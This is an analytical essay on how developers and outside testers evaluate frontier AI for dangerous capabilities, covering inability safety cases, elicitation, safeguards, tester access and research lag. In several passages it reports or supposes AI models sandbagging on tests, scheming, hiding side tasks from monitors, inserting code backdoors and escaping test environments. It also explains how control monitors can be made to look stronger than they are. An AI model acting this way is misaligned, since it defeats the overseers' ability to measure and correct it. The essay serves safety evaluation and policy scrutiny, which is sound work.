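If a system fails 3,000 independent hacking puzzles in a row, its success rate on puzzles like those is probably below 0.1%. A developer who wants to claim that the system can't help anyone break into a power station needs more than that number, because a power station isn't a puzzle. Getting from the test to the claim takes four steps:

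1. Name the harm, including who might cause it and how.
2. Choose proxy tasks, which are safe, measurable tasks that stand in for the harmful ones.
3. Elicit the system's best performance on those tasks.
4. Extrapolate from the results to the harm.

### What has to be true at each step

Suppose a museum's managers worry that someone with no training could use an AI system to steal customers' card details from the ticket server. Their testers can't invite people to attack the real server, so they set hacking puzzles instead.

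Naming the harm is useful only if the testers also think of the ways it could happen. A thief might get the same card details by phoning an employee and reading a script the system wrote, and hacking puzzles don't test whether the system can write one.

The proxy tasks should be ones that a system must be able to do in order to cause the harm. Failing them then rules the harm out:

$$(\text{can cause harm} \Rightarrow \text{passes proxy}) \quad\text{gives}\quad (\text{fails proxy} \Rightarrow \text{cannot cause harm}).$$

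An easy proxy is therefore better than a hard one for supporting an inability claim. A system could fail every puzzle and still help the thief if the puzzles require finding an undiscovered flaw but the museum's server has a flaw that has been public for years.

Elicitation has to come close to the best performance that anyone covered by the claim could get from the system. Extrapolating from the results means assuming that they carry over from the puzzles to the server and will stay true for as long as the claim is supposed to last.

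The developer needs all four steps to hold. If each has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that all four hold is at least 80%, because the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 20%. If a step is wrong, the tests give no good reason to think the system is safe, though they don't show that it is dangerous either.

### What people could bring out, and what deployment could

Testers often want to know the most that people could get out of a model. They form a red team, a group that plays the attackers, and treat its best result as an upper limit on what real attackers could do. Whether that is reasonable depends on how the red team's skill and labour compare with those of real attackers. A hundred full-time testers probably outnumber the lone terrorists who might try to misuse a model, and most of them are probably more skilled. They can't match the world's open-source programmers,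 but those programmers publish their methods, so the red team can use those methods as soon as a lone terrorist can.

A model might also do something dangerous that nobody asked for, in response to a situation it meets in deployment. Suppose the museum's system writes code all year and, in one situation out of thousands, adds a backdoor, a hidden way into the server. Because there is no human attacker to compare the testers with, evaluators can build a stand-in for the model, for instance by prompting a copy to attack as well as it can, and count how many backdoors it gets past the people and programs that check the code. The count puts an upper limit on what the deployed model would do only if the stand-in is at least as dangerous.

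That condition is hard to establish when the model might be holding back. Including some harmful tasks in helpful-only training should remove a general reluctance to do them, but it might not remove sandbagging that is limited to the few tests that matter most. The developer then needs separate reasons to think sandbagging is unlikely.

### Why evaluators need an advantage

Twenty testers working full-time for four weeks put in about 3,200 hours. If a million people use the model after its release, and one in a thousand of them spends ten hours trying to misuse it, those thousand people put in 10,000 hours. Evaluators rarely put in more hours than the people they are imitating, so they need better access to the model than those people will have.

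If someone could later build a better scaffold than the testers used, a low test score does not support a claim that a system cannot cause a harm. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example. In a test called CyberSecEval 2, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, a common kind of software flaw. A later project, Naptime, put the same model in a new scaffold, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them with several attempts.

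Evaluators can test a helpful-only model and fine-tune it for the dangerous task, which gives them an advantage over the public, who can only send prompts that the developer monitors. They lose this advantage if the developer publishes the weights or somebody steals them. An inability claim that relies on the advantage therefore also depends on the developer keeping the weights secure. Barnett and Thiergart cite experts who believe that determined states could steal the weights of frontier models. They add that such states may not bother to steal a model that is no better than their own specialists, unless it lets them automate attacks on a new scale.

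### An inability argument, claim by claim

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, wrote out the argument in full. Their standard is demanding. The system must be unable to cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even if the developer published the weights and removed every restriction. A red team first lists strategies that users or the system itself could follow. The developer then has to support five claims:

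| Claim | Where the support comes from |
|---|---|
| A system that fails the proxy tasks can't carry out the listed strategies | Expert analysis of each strategy |
| The system fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning | Test results |
| Fine-tuning reliably brings out the abilities that the tasks need | Research on elicitation |
| The system will go on failing as it learns or as people modify it | Monitoring, forecasts and a safety margin |
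| The red team is good enough at finding strategies, compared with users and the system | A comparison with likely attackers, and a safety margin |

The proxy claim can easily fail. In one of their examples, the harm is a system surviving and copying itself on the internet by earning money, and the proxy is setting up an account on Mechanical Turk, a site that pays people for small online jobs. A system that can't get past that site's sign-up page might still earn money somewhere else.

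The middle of the argument depends mostly on elicitation. If fine-tuning does not reliably bring out the abilities, the second claim is only a report of low scores. Clymer and colleagues concede that the assumptions behind this use of fine-tuning "are currently not well understood". The last two claims also depend on elicitation, because a better scaffold could appear after release, and the red team will probably not have found the best one for any given task.

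The main remedy that Clymer and colleagues propose is a large safety margin. Developers can test the system on easier versions of the dangerous task and measure how far the hardest version it manages is from the real task. If the margin is large enough, they think this argument alone could reduce the risk to an acceptable level. They rate it as weak in only one respect, which is how far it extends to more powerful systems. A system that could automate half of a large economy's mental work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities.

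### A template for cyberattacks

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) applies the same reasoning to hacking. The template breaks a broad claim into narrower ones until test results can support them directly.

| Part of the argument | What the developer claims | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of attack | Neither familiar attacks nor new kinds of attack create unacceptable risk | Tests for familiar attacks, monitoring after release for new ones |
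| Risk model | The system can't raise a technical non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" in attacking vital infrastructure | Expert analysis of the easiest ways to do damage |
| Proxy tasks | Two sets of hacking puzzles, on finding flaws and on exploiting them, predict real attacks | Expert opinion, and trials with people at each skill level |
| Results | The system scores below the apprentice's level in each kind of test | Automated tests, and tests in which people use the system |
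| Quality of the tests | The results contain no serious errors, and the evaluators brought out the system's abilities | Outside review, records of elicitation, fine-tuning |

The row on new kinds of attack is unusual because no test supports it. Goemans and colleagues accept that developers can't test for attacks nobody has imagined. Instead, the developer promises to watch for such attacks, revise the safety case if one appears, and take the system offline in an emergency. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that this plan could fail because damage might happen faster than the response, or because a company has strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a product.

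The rest of the template depends on the last row. Even with an excellent analysis of attacks and well-chosen puzzles, a low score would support none of the claims above that row if the evaluators used a poor scaffold. Goemans and colleagues divide the risk of underestimating a system into sandbagging and ordinary lack of effort by evaluators. How much effort is enough depends on the attacker, and for skilled groups they largely adopt METR's rule for when to stop.

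Even then, a skilled group may know a technique that it has not published, and a state may have a private collection of software flaws to train the model on. For both problems, Goemans and colleagues rely on setting the danger threshold conservatively, which is another form of safety margin, but they give no rule for how conservative it should be. They also assume, without evidence, that sandbagging and lack of effort are the only ways elicitation can fail.

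The template treats each claim as true or false, though its designers suggest adding probabilities later. Doing so could lower confidence in the argument as a whole, since ten independent claims that are each 95% likely to be true have only about a 60% chance of all being true.

Developers could hardly complete this template for a leading model today. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, says AISI reported in May 2026 that the length of hacking tasks frontier models can finish on their own had been doubling every few months. In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the production systems of the AI platform Hugging Face, so nobody could plausibly argue that those models lacked the skill of an apprentice.

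### DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an inability case about scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals that its developer did not intend. It concerns the use of the model Gemini 2.5 Pro inside the company. One premise is that a misaligned system could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances and the ability to use that knowledge. The other premise is that the model lacks at least one of them:

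$$\text{harm} \Rightarrow (\text{stealth} \wedge \text{awareness}), \qquad \neg\,\text{stealth} \,\vee\, \neg\,\text{awareness}.$$

If both premises are true, the harm can't happen. The argument still holds if DeepMind is wrong about stealth or about awareness, as long as it isn't wrong about both. If the chance of error on each is 10% and the errors are independent, the chance of being wrong about both is 1%. But poor elicitation or sandbagging could affect both sets of tests, and then the chance could be close to 10%.

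*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review by six outside reviewers. Each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or about four person-months in total. They had little contact with DeepMind beyond a clarification at the start and a chance for the company to comment on their draft.

They praised much about DeepMind's case. The claim is clear, and it avoids the harder problem of proving that the model has good intentions. DeepMind published its tests as well as its reasoning. The case is also open about its structure, its reliance on tests and some of the ways it could fail, more so than most public arguments for releasing a frontier model.

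To weigh the test results, the reviewers considered how much more likely each result would be if a claim were true than if it were false:

$$\frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{claim true})}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{claim false})}.$$

They gave verdicts in words because any numbers would have been highly subjective, but invented numbers can illustrate the reasoning. Suppose a model without stealth would fail the tests 90% of the time, and a model that could be stealthy in the tests would fail them 30% of the time. Failure is then three times as likely if the model lacks this ability, so it raises the probability that the model lacks it from, say, 50% to 75%. But a model that can be stealthy only with the tools and memory it has in real use might fail the tests 60% of the time. Failure is only 1.5 times as likely for a model without stealth as for this one, so it would raise a 50% probability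 that the model lacks stealth to only 60%.

| | Moderate support | Weak support |
|---|---|---|
| Stealth | The model does not robustly show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks | It lacks the stealth that would matter in deployment |
| Situational awareness | It does not reliably find and remove hidden limits in these tasks | It lacks the basic awareness that would matter in deployment |

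The test results support the claim less strongly because DeepMind mostly tested the model alone, while its staff would use it as part of a larger system. A prompt can tell the system about its circumstances, and memory can build up that knowledge over many sessions. A scaffold can link steps that each look harmless. The tests also overlap. Nine of the eleven tests of awareness depend on whether the model notices that it must change a settings file to finish a task, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests.

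The reviewers also doubted that severe harm requires great stealth. DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight prevents all but the most skilled employees from doing severe damage, so an AI system under similar oversight would need similar skill. The reviewers pointed to a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, which crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024, and a bad software release that lost the trading firm Knight Capital more than 460 million dollars in 2012. Nobody had to hide anything in either case. The CrowdStrike outage meets the reviewers' definition of severe harm, which starts at a billion dollars, but the Knight Capital loss does not.

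### How a developer might reply

DeepMind could answer that these were accidents and that its case is about scheming. That is true of the body of the paper, but the formal claim at the top is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", which also covers accidents caused by misalignment. Narrowing that claim to scheming would meet only part of the objection, because a system that wanted to do damage could make one change that looked like an accident.

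The reviewers list 20 objections and credit DeepMind with having noted ten of them itself, including sandbagging, poor elicitation and weaker oversight of AI systems than of people. They object that DeepMind listed these ten problems without estimating the risk they leave or explaining why that risk is acceptable.

A developer could most strongly object to the reviewers' standard, because no AI developer could meet it and failing it therefore doesn't distinguish a careful case from a careless one. The reviewers judged the case as support for a decision to deploy, although they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it for one or meant it as research. They note that systems able to cause severe harm typically need failure rates of around one in a billion. By the rule of three, showing that with tests alone would take about three billion runs without a failure. The reviewers largely accept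 the objection and say that the gaps reflect the state of the field. They conclude that tests of behaviour alone can't provide enough support, and that developers need other kinds of evidence, such as evidence about how they build and supervise their systems.

Another problem is how long such a claim holds. DeepMind expected its case to cover the model's immediate successors for four months, but did not tie that limit to anything measurable. Its engineers were presumably trying to make those successors better at planning and at understanding their surroundings, and such improvements would undermine the case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) explains that engineers in older industries keep a safety case up to date from the start of development until they retire the system. The reviewers recommend the same for AI, with a list of events that would force a new assessment, such as a better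 scaffold or a wider deployment.

A claim can also fail in a new setting. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues tried to apply DeepMind's safety case to an imaginary robot manufacturer that wants an AI system to write its product code. They withdrew DeepMind's premise about oversight. They also had to account for code already in robots sold to customers, because switching off the model would not remove it.

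### Can anyone justify the assumptions?

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that developers should publish every assumption behind a safety claim based on tests, and that outside experts should check those assumptions. It also argues that regulators should stop the system's development if the developer can't justify them.

They think this might be possible for misuse. Evaluators would need to find every route that malicious people could find, understand the threats as well as those people do, and elicit at least as much from the model. That is difficult, but it requires evaluators only to match what other people can do.

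Barnett and Thiergart currently see no way to justify the assumptions for systems that act on their own. Such a system might notice a route to harm that people would miss, and follow it without needing the skills that the proxy tasks measure. Evaluators would also have to get close to the true limit of its abilities, and they would have no human attacker to compare against when judging how close they need to get.

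Claims about future models rest on further assumptions. Developers hope that warning signs, which researchers call precursor capabilities, will appear before a dangerous ability does, and early enough for the next round of tests to catch them. Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody can currently show that this will happen, because one improvement in training could produce the warning sign and the dangerous ability at the same time.

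Other researchers accept most of these limits but still think a limited claim is worth making. Goemans and colleagues say that even an imperfect safety case makes a developer's reasoning more rigorous and reveals where people disagree. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it used projected benchmark results as a rough upper limit on the model's real-world abilities and compared them with the abilities a serious threat would need. It also listed the assumptions behind the assessment, such as that training had not given the model a reason to hide information, alongside OpenAI's statements about them. METR had tried a similar checklist with GPT-5, and its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that OpenAI's answers increased METR's confidence in the measurements.

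METR treats benchmarks as an upper limit on real-world performance because agents have rarely done as well in practice as on benchmarks. Barnett and Thiergart warn that a system could do much better in practice than in a controlled test. Both can be right, because METR describes what usually happens and Barnett and Thiergart describe what could happen in the best case for an attacker. METR's rule is therefore more convincing for harms that would arise from ordinary use than for harms that need only one skilled person to find the right scaffold.

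Failing a sensitive test can be strong evidence that a system lacks an ability. Nobody seriously thinks that GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, could run a cyberattack. So Barnett and Thiergart go too far when they say that failing to elicit an ability does not, on its own, provide strong evidence that the system lacks it. Their argument is strongest when there is only a small margin between what the system can do in tests and what causing the harm would require. For systems that act on their own, it is hard to know whether that margin is large enough. Their demand that developers state their assumptions is much easier to accept, because a reader can't judge a claim if the developer leaves out the steps between the score and the harm. AI Lab Watch complains in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that companies usually don't explain why their models' results, which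 often look strong, indicate safety.

### When "it can't" stops being true

As models improve, they will eventually pass tests they once failed, and the results will no longer show that they are harmless. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) therefore expected early safety cases to rely on inability and later ones to rely on other arguments. Developers can instead make what Clymer and colleagues call a control argument, that the system can't cause the harm given the safeguards around it. They compare the system to a robber who might steal a diamond. An inability argument is like showing that the robber is a baby, and a control argument is like showing that the robber is in jail.

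In an interview for Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, Buck Shlegeris, a researcher who works on safeguards, predicted that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". Companies soon stopped relying on these arguments for biological weapons. The AI Lab Watch article *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* reports that between May and August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI each began to say that their strongest models might have dangerous biological abilities and that safeguards kept the models safe.

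A company doesn't need proof that its system is dangerous to switch from arguing that the system can't cause a harm to arguing that safeguards will prevent it. OpenAI turned on its biological safeguards for GPT-5 without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. That is a sensible response to an inconclusive test, but Buhl and colleagues point out that control arguments rest on less established methods than inability arguments, and that developers will depend on control arguments when the stakes are higher.

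Developers who rely on safeguards still need elicitation to know how strong those safeguards must be. Suppose people send a model 10,000 requests for help with an attack, and a filter lets 1% of them through. If each of those 100 requests has a 1% chance of leading to a successful attack, there will be about one attack. If poor elicitation hid a true chance of 20%, there will be about 20, and the filter would have to let through only 0.05% of requests to bring the number back to one.

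Elicitation matters even more when the safeguard is meant to stop the model itself. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* proposes studying whether a company's internal agents "could get away with serious harm without being caught". To test this, a red team gets a model to attempt sabotage and counts how often a monitor notices. If the red team draws out only clumsy attempts, the monitor will catch nearly all of them and look better than it is. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) argues that control arguments will therefore also fail once systems are about as capable as human experts, because a red team can then hardly claim to have found the best attack those systems could make. The developer would then have to show that the system reliably behaves as intended even when it could do harm.

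## What do developers, outside testers and regulators do in practice?

Developers decide how hard to look for dangerous abilities in their AI systems, and usually how much others learn about the search. Company policies, new laws in Europe and California, and a few outside testers have so far limited that freedom only a little.

### What frameworks and laws ask for

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which a company describes how it will identify and limit catastrophic risks from its models. It typically sets thresholds, meaning levels of model ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards. If the company's tests don't bring out everything a model can do, the model can pass a threshold without the company noticing.

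The frameworks that the leading developers published in 2025 all dealt with elicitation. OpenAI's April framework aimed to approximate what the attacker in its threat model could get out of a model, by testing a version that hardly ever refuses, with the most capable settings and the best available scaffolds. Anthropic's May framework called for testing models without safety training that might hide an ability, and for considering the scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompting that a realistic attacker would have. Google DeepMind's February framework was less specific, and aimed to give the model suitable scaffolding so that the tests would cover systems people were likely to build.

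The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, asks the developers who sign it to use state-of-the-art elicitation. It should at least match the efforts of the relevant attackers and the conditions of expected use, and reduce the risk that a model deceives its testers. Matching an attacker is a sensible standard, but outsiders can check whether a developer meets it only if the developer says which attacker it assumed and how it matched that attacker's efforts.

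Companies also revise their frameworks often. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists, among other changes, new thresholds for automating AI research and for developing novel biological and chemical weapons. A statement that a model is below a threshold therefore needs to include the dates of both the threshold and the model.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether a company matches its elicitation effort to that of likely attackers. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

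The scores are for written commitments, so a company may do more or less than it promises. Stelling and colleagues also acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Their more damaging finding is that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, which makes it hard to establish afterwards whether they kept their word.

The wording of developers' safety frameworks matters more now that the law refers to them. Developers of the riskiest general-purpose models can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing the code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets the code's criteria. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation of their own framework. Under the Californian rule, a company that promises a month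 of fine-tuning and then skips it takes a larger legal risk than one that promises only "appropriate" elicitation, even though the specific promise tells the public more. A regulator could hardly prove that a company broke the vaguer promise.

### Why Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5 fell short

Anthropic uses two capability levels for chemical and biological (CB) weapons. A model at CB-1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon. A model at CB-2 could do the work of the experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 placed the model at CB-1 but not CB-2.

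The judgment relies heavily on a comparison with Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released three weeks earlier.

| Step in the argument | Support that Anthropic gives | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2 | Tests run by people and automated tests | Mythos 5.1 may have been close to the threshold |
| Opus 5.5 is about as capable in this field | Its results "differed only modestly" | A modest gain matters if the threshold is near |
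| Opus 5.5 still has disqualifying weaknesses | It did not improve on several of those found in Mythos 5.1 | More elicitation might correct them |
| These weaknesses limit how far it can replace rare experts | Anthropic's reading of the failures | A skilled team might work around them |

Anthropic says in its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 that it holds the first of these judgments "with some uncertainty". The automated tests for CB-2 included modelling and designing RNA sequences, and predicting whether the protein shell of AAV, a virus used in gene therapy, would package properly. These proxy tasks measure skills that a weapons designer might need.

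When a conclusion about one model rests on a comparison with another, any doubt about the other model carries over. If Anthropic were 80% sure that Mythos 5.1 fell short of the threshold and 90% sure that Opus 5.5 was no more capable in the relevant ways, the comparison alone would guarantee only 70% confidence that Opus 5.5 fell short. These numbers are invented, since Anthropic gives its uncertainty in words. Its judgment about Mythos 5, the model before Mythos 5.1, was much less clear than its judgments about earlier models, so the company has been working near this threshold for several releases.

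The weaknesses add a different kind of evidence, because a model that repeatedly makes a mistake no competent expert would make can't replace the expert, however good its average score. The argument holds as long as one such weakness remains, even if Opus 5.5 has improved on some of the others. But the remaining weakness has to be a real limit. Under METR's protocol, testers would try to correct a mistake with better prompts, tools or training before counting it as real.

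In its summary of the weapons finding, Anthropic doesn't say which version of Opus 5.5 it tested, or give the prompts, tools, token budgets or number of attempts. Elsewhere in the summary, it does say that it used a helpful-only version to test whether the model could run a covert influence campaign.

Naming the version tested doesn't always make clear which safeguards were active. In the introduction to the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic says the model has "no safeguards" and reflects the underlying capabilities. But it also says Mythos 5.1 has *more permissive* safeguards than Fable 5.1, the version for general use, and mentions a separate helpful-only version that has none. Mythos 5.1 without its filters may still have had the training that makes a model refuse, so a reader needs to know whether the filters, the refusal training or both were absent in a given test.

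A model may also sandbag, or deliberately underperform on tests. Anthropic found no instances of this when it monitored Mythos 5.1, but it also found that the model was among the most capable it had tested at controlling the content of its written reasoning and at finishing hidden side tasks undetected. The company took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor, which makes the failure to find sandbagging somewhat less reassuring.

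The outside checks cover less than they might seem to. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR and Frontier Design as external evaluators that tested the model before release. METR (2026) looked at how far Opus 5.5 could speed up AI research, so its work provides no evidence either way about weapons. METR also states that it did not set out to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds.

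A sceptical biologist also can't settle the question by buying access and repeating the tests. Anthropic sells Opus 5.5 with expanded biological safeguards, so some failures would come from the safeguards blocking answers rather than from the model's lack of ability. Outsiders would need the helpful-only version to check Anthropic's measurements, though they can check its reasoning without it.

This evidence makes it reasonable to believe that Opus 5.5 did not perform like a rare expert in the settings Anthropic tried. But the threshold concerns what a well-resourced team could get the model to do, and the evidence on that is weaker. Such a team could spend months on scaffolds and pair the model with specialists who catch its worst mistakes.

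The result also goes out of date quickly. By 11 November, seven weeks later, Anthropic had introduced a stronger model, Mythos 5.2, with its own system card. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the card in detail.

### When a safeguard looks like inability

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, shows how a safeguard can spoil a test without the tester knowing. Its cybersecurity filters passed certain requests to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 therefore scored about the same as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests, although the model behind the filters was far more capable.

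That month, testers complained that Fable 5 also had safeguards that Anthropic had not disclosed. They could not tell whether the model was unable to do a task or a safeguard had stopped it. Testers can count open refusals and set them aside, but when a safeguard has a substitute model answer instead, the weaker answer looks like a failure by the model being tested.

Suppose the main model would solve 80% of a set of tasks, the substitute would solve 20%, and a filter redirects half of the requests at random. The score is then

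$$0.5 \times 80\% + 0.5 \times 20\% = 50\%.$$

Testers who know which requests the filter redirected can leave them out and recover the 80%, but those who don't know will report 50%. If the filter redirects every dangerous request, those testers will report 20% for exactly the tasks that a safety claim concerns, and rerunning the tests won't help.

Safeguards also change after release. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic reduced the model's biology blocks by about 85% because they had stopped too many harmless requests. Anthropic kept the blocks on work that could also be used to cause harm, such as virology and toxicology. An outside group that ran the same biology test in July and again in late August could have seen the score rise even though the model's weights had not changed. A test report therefore needs to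 include the date and the state of the safeguards as well as the model's name.

### Reporting results before and after safeguards

Developers could remove much of this confusion by publishing two results for each dangerous task, one from a version of the system without safeguards and one from the version people can use. Each combination of results has a different meaning.

| Without safeguards | With safeguards | Likely explanation |
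|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | The model may lack the ability, if elicitation was good |
| High | Low | The model has the ability, and the safeguards block these requests |
| High | High | The model has the ability, and the safeguards don't work |
| Low | High | Something is wrong with the test or with the version without safeguards |

Nobody can tell the first two rows apart using only the second result, yet they call for different precautions. In the first case, an attacker gains little by stealing the weights or finding a jailbreak (a prompt that gets past the safeguards). In the second, the developer has to protect the weights and keep the safeguards working for as long as the model is in use.

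The last row can show whether the conversion weakened the model. Training a model to stop refusing can damage its other skills, and a careless conversion might make a strong model mediocre. If the converted model does worse than the original on harmless tasks in the same field, testers should not use it to support an inability claim.

Anthropic explains in the Mythos 5.1 card that it tested either Mythos 5.1 or the more heavily safeguarded Fable 5.1, depending on the context, and that it notes which one it used. Readers therefore know which of the two produced a result, but may not get results from both for the same task.

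On a test of running influence campaigns, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with a threshold for harmful manipulation. The company called this result inconclusive because the test seemed too easy to distinguish between strong models and the targets were simulated people. These doubts are fair, but they also apply to low scores, since failing to persuade a simulated person is imperfect evidence about real people.

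Developers could publish a rough level of ability for each model version and give the details, such as the prompts that worked best, only to vetted testers. A developer may object that attackers could use published high scores to choose which model to attack. This is a good reason to withhold the details but a weaker one for hiding whether the ability exists, because a determined attacker will probably try the strongest models anyway.

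### What outside testers need

Outside testers can repeat a developer's work, or look for what it missed, only if they have access that ordinary customers don't.

| Access | What it lets testers find out |
|---|---|
| A helpful-only version | Whether refusal training is hiding an ability |
| Filters and fallbacks switched off | Whether something outside the model caused a failure |
| Fine-tuning | Whether some training on the task brings out an ability, or removes sandbagging |
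| The model's full written reasoning | Why a run failed, and whether the model thought it was being tested |
| The developer's own scaffold and settings | Whether the testers' tools held the model back |
| Time and a large token budget | Whether the model succeeds after long runs and repairs |

A helpful-only version and switched-off filters are separate items because a model without refusal training still fails if a filter deletes its answer. If only the filters are off, the model can still decline.

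Recent practice covers part of the list. For its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final version and a "railfree" one, presumably without the usual guardrails. OpenAI also supplied the model's raw reasoning and a guide for outside assessors on setting up its Codex scaffold. METR does not mention fine-tuning among the things it received. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what METR published.

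METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Mythos 5.1, with the model's reasoning visible. Most of its evidence came from Anthropic, including the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR added a small number of its own tests. Relying mainly on Anthropic's evidence is an efficient use of two weeks, but an error in Anthropic's elicitation would affect most of the evidence. For Opus 5.5, METR again had ten business days and used five tasks. In both cases, METR drafted a summary that Anthropic could edit, then approved the final text.

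Ten business days is a short time for elicitation, since METR's protocol allows about a month. One person works about 80 hours in that time, enough to read 160 failed runs at half an hour each, but with no time left to fix anything. Testers under such a deadline can find abilities the developer missed, but if they don't find an ability, that adds little support to a claim that the model lacks it.

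Wider access is also risky, because testers then have to contain a model with fewer restraints. During outside testing of Mythos 5.1, one of Anthropic's partners saw the model exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files outside that environment. Anthropic rated the incident low severity. Testers who receive helpful-only versions of the strongest models need secure computers as well as good prompts, and few organisations have both.

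Anthropic's compliance framework for the Californian law and the EU code provides for outside evaluators to test versions of a model with harmlessness training, without it, or both. This makes the right kind of access possible, but it also allows an evaluation in which testers see only the version with harmlessness training.

### What testers may publish

Testers' access helps the public only as far as they can report what they find. In autumn 2026, Anthropic gave METR extensive non-public data to examine how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by describing what Anthropic removed.

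Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR was also free to share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

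METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were uncertain how to combine it. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment on points where another expert might have read the evidence differently.

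Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote an October review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, under terms that let Anthropic veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic redacted nothing, and its feedback led only to minor changes. However, the reviewers had seen only the company's internal risk report, so they could assess its argument but not check the data behind it. The lack of redactions is therefore little reassurance, because the reviewers may have seen nothing worth redacting.

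Outside review can still change what the public knows. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was low. One reason was that Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with problems in its sample size, questions and framing.

In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Someone who read only Anthropic's report would have had no independent reason to suspect that. As this case shows, two groups can agree that the risk is low and still disagree about what the models can do, so a conclusion of "low risk" can't stand in for a statement about ability.

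### How far published research lags behind

Policymakers, doctors and lawyers get much of their knowledge of AI from academic papers, whose authors rarely have special access. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 and found 112,303 candidates, of which 18,574 evaluated language models. They then measured how far the tested models were behind the best publicly available model at the time.

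Their scale was the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number and sets GPT-5 at 150. The median paper was 10.45 points behind, across the 12,668 papers they could score, and the gap grew by about four points a year. For comparison, 7.9 points separate Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Claude Opus 4.5, which is a major version newer and belongs to a higher tier.

Gringras and Salahshoor distinguish three causes: researchers may test an old model, test a cheaper one such as GPT-4o mini when a stronger model from the same family was already available, or fail to report settings such as tools, scaffolds and reasoning. Among full-text articles on models that can reason before answering, only 21.2% disclosed whether reasoning was switched on. In abstracts, the figure was 2.2%.

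These omissions turn narrow results into broad claims about what AI cannot do. About half of the abstracts (52.5%, after a statistical correction) contained conclusions about "AI" in general. Suppose a clinical team tests GPT-4o mini without reasoning, tools or web search, and writes that language models fail at diagnosis. The result may be accurate for that configuration, but a health official who reads only the abstract will probably take it as a finding about the systems hospitals can buy today.

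Small losses can add up. If nine settings each leave a system with 95% of the performance it would have had, and the effects multiply, it keeps

$$0.95^9 \approx 63\%,$$

and at 90% each it keeps 39%. Gringras and Salahshoor offer this as an illustration. Real settings interact, and some of their own example figures compare different models as well as different settings.

The headline gap may also be too large, because only 18.4% of the full-text papers said when the researchers ran their tests, and the audit had to estimate the date for many of the others. If an estimated date is too late, the audit may compare the tested model with one that had not yet been released, which would overstate the gap. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Those papers may come from more careful researchers, so the true figure for the whole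 literature could be between the two or outside that range. Both measures show a lag, but the smaller one is less than half the difference in index score between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5.

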